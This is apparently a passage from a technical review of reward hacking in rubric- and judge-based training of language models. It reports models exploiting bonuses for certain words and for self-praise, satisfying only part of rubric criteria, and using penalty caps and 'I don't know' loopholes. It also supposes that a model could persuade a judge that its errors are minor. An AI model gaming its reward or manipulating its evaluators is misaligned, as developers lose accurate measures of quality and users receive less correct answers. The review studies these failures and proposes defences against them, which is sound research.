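On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model was exploiting a bonus for certain words by about training step 116, but did not exploit a bonus for self-praise until about step 478. A developer who checked for gaming only once, early in training, could have missed the exploitation of the self-praise bonus.

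No one has tested whether a model would learn to persuade a judge that an error is minor. Severity grading gives the model an extra opportunity to influence the score, because the judge decides how serious an error is as well as whether there is one. If a severe error loses 9 points and a minor one loses 1, a remark such as "the exact figure rarely matters" could reduce the penalty by 8 points without hiding the error.

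### Gaming weighted rubrics

Rubrics in this research are weighted lists of criteria, like HealthBench's. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on such rubrics for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded some versions, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded others. A panel of three leading models not used in the training then checked the judges' decisions.

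Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. On medical questions, the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a reply satisfied only one part of a two-part criterion, for example by stating a dose but not the daily maximum.

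The rubrics caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. When the panel was given the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

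The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to being correct or leaving out something undesirable. During training, replies became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that the imbalance caused these changes, because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

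A heavy severity weight on a criterion can penalise only the error that the criterion describes. Experts can list what a good reply about insulin should include, but not every dangerous falsehood a model might invent. So an evaluator also needs a general penalty for false claims that no criterion mentions.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw similar gaming with newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on the hard part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini's score for the test replies climbed to 72 percent, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. If the stronger judge had only been stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would not have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

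Their partial remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. Late in training, ignoring about half raised the average score from the stronger judge by 2 points on medical questions and by 7 on science questions, but the scores still declined from their peaks. With severity weights, this method would keep the criteria's relative influence roughly the same on average, but the criterion against a lethal dose would be missing from about half the steps. A developer could exempt the criteria for the most dangerous errors, but the model could then learn to exploit those criteria.

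### How caps create free errors

A cap on penalties, like AgenticFinBench's cap on scores, can make further errors free. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, use a cap in training a model to write interactive web applications. They add up penalties *p* for unmet requirements and set the reward for an application that runs at

reward = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − *P*), where *P* is the smaller of Σ*p* and a limit just below 1.

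The penalty for failing a requirement depends on how important the requirement is and how badly the application fails it, and ranges from 0.02 for a small visual flaw to 0.35 for a missing core function.

| Missing core functions | Sum of penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.05 | Just above 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.40 | Just above 0.20 |

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is capped, so a fourth missing function does not lower the reward any further. The cap ensures that a bad application that runs still scores higher than one that crashes. But if a medical reward used the same numbers for dangerous falsehoods, a reply with three would score the same as a reply with ten. If all of a model's attempts at a question were past the limit, training would not favor the least harmful one.

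*PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a floor and a cap in a benchmark for simulated mental health patients, which trainee interviewers can practise on. One score measures whether the patient sticks to the facts in a written profile. It starts at 5 and cannot fall below 1. A minor error deducts 0.8 points, a material one 1.8 and a severe one 3. Only the worst error in each turn of the conversation counts. If errors occur in more than one turn, each of those turns after the first adds 0.2 to the penalty. Any severe error caps the score at 2.

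One severe error therefore gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is already the cap, so other errors in the same turn add no penalty. A minor error in another turn brings the total penalty to 3 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 4 and the score to 1. After that, the simulated patient can invent anything without further penalty.

With DeepSeek as the judge, one of the five simulators averaged exactly 1.000 and another 1.007, so nearly all their interviews were at the floor, the lowest possible score. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores which of the two made more errors. Nobody has reported training a model on this benchmark, so it is only a prediction that a model would learn to exploit the unpenalized errors.

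An evaluator can keep scores above a minimum and still penalize every error. For example, each severe error could halve the remaining score, giving 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, although the tenth error would lower the score very little.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen and colleagues give no partial credit. Their program retrieves web pages related to the question, and a model compares the whole reply with them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so adding filler can't make up for a false claim.

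| Reward used to train Qwen3-8B | False claims in long replies (%) | Short questions answered wrongly (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' VeriScore version | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The model seems to have dropped mostly false claims. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It declined to answer 55 percent of obscure trivia questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 percent.

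The reward also has a loophole, because it gives 1 point for "I don't know", the same as for a right answer. Under the answer-or-abstain formula, with no penalty for errors and 1 point for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 100 percent, so a model trained only to maximize the reward would answer almost nothing. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model began giving very short, uninformative replies.

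An all-or-nothing reward also can't reflect how serious an error is. A reply that gets a middle name wrong and one that recommends a lethal dose both get 0, and once a reply contains one error, further errors don't lower its reward. Multiplying the reward by 9 on dangerous questions wouldn't help, because Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO, which cancels a multiplier applied to every reply to a question.

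A model may also learn very little from an all-or-nothing reward when perfect answers are rare. If every attempt has some flaw, they all get 0, and the model can't learn which was better. When Jin and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward for their web applications, the share that passed a benchmark rose only from 26.85 to 27.00 percent. Their graded reward raised it to 33.00 percent.

A compromise would be to give 0 for any dangerous falsehood and deduct points for lesser errors. Padding an answer could then offset a wrong date but not a wrong dose. The model could still gain by persuading the judge that a dangerous error was a lesser one, so that classification would need particularly careful checking.

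### What the other defences cost

Penalising omissions makes silence and vagueness less rewarding. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures how many of the relevant facts a reply covers, with more weight on the important ones, and combines this with the share of the reply's claims that are true. As with NOHARM, compiling the list of relevant facts takes a lot of work. Rewarding coverage can also bring back long replies with more false claims, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics seem to have done. The penalty for false claims has to stay strong enough to prevent this.

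A model can't lower the weights with milder wording if they are fixed before it answers. Jin and colleagues write the requirements and rank their importance in advance, and use the same list for every attempt at a task. However, a judge still decides afterwards how badly an application fails each requirement. Fixing one weight for a whole question leaves less to the judge but is cruder. If every false claim in a reply about insulin lost 9 points, a wrong date for its discovery would lose as much as a wrong dose.

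Audits by a judge not used in training can show when a rising score no longer reflects better answers. Yang and colleagues ran an audit every 20 training steps with a stronger judge. It was 20 times as expensive as the training judge, so they could afford it only for occasional checks, not for every reply. A developer could stop training when the stronger judge's score peaks, or return to the version saved at that point.

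Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and the check measures how likely the model would have been to write the same replies without the rubric. This measure followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end and showed no sign of a problem. But because the check uses the rubric, it can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things.

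The same is true of a fresh judge who grades with the training rubric, since the panel reached opposite verdicts with and without it. At least some auditors should therefore see only the question and the reply. When penalties are weighted by severity, they should also check the most dangerous questions separately, because an average could hide a few serious errors or needless refusals.

Automatic judges also need human checks. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two annotators reviewed 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65 percent of its rejections. A heavy penalty for rejected claims could therefore train the model to avoid important facts that are hard to find online, even when it would state them correctly.
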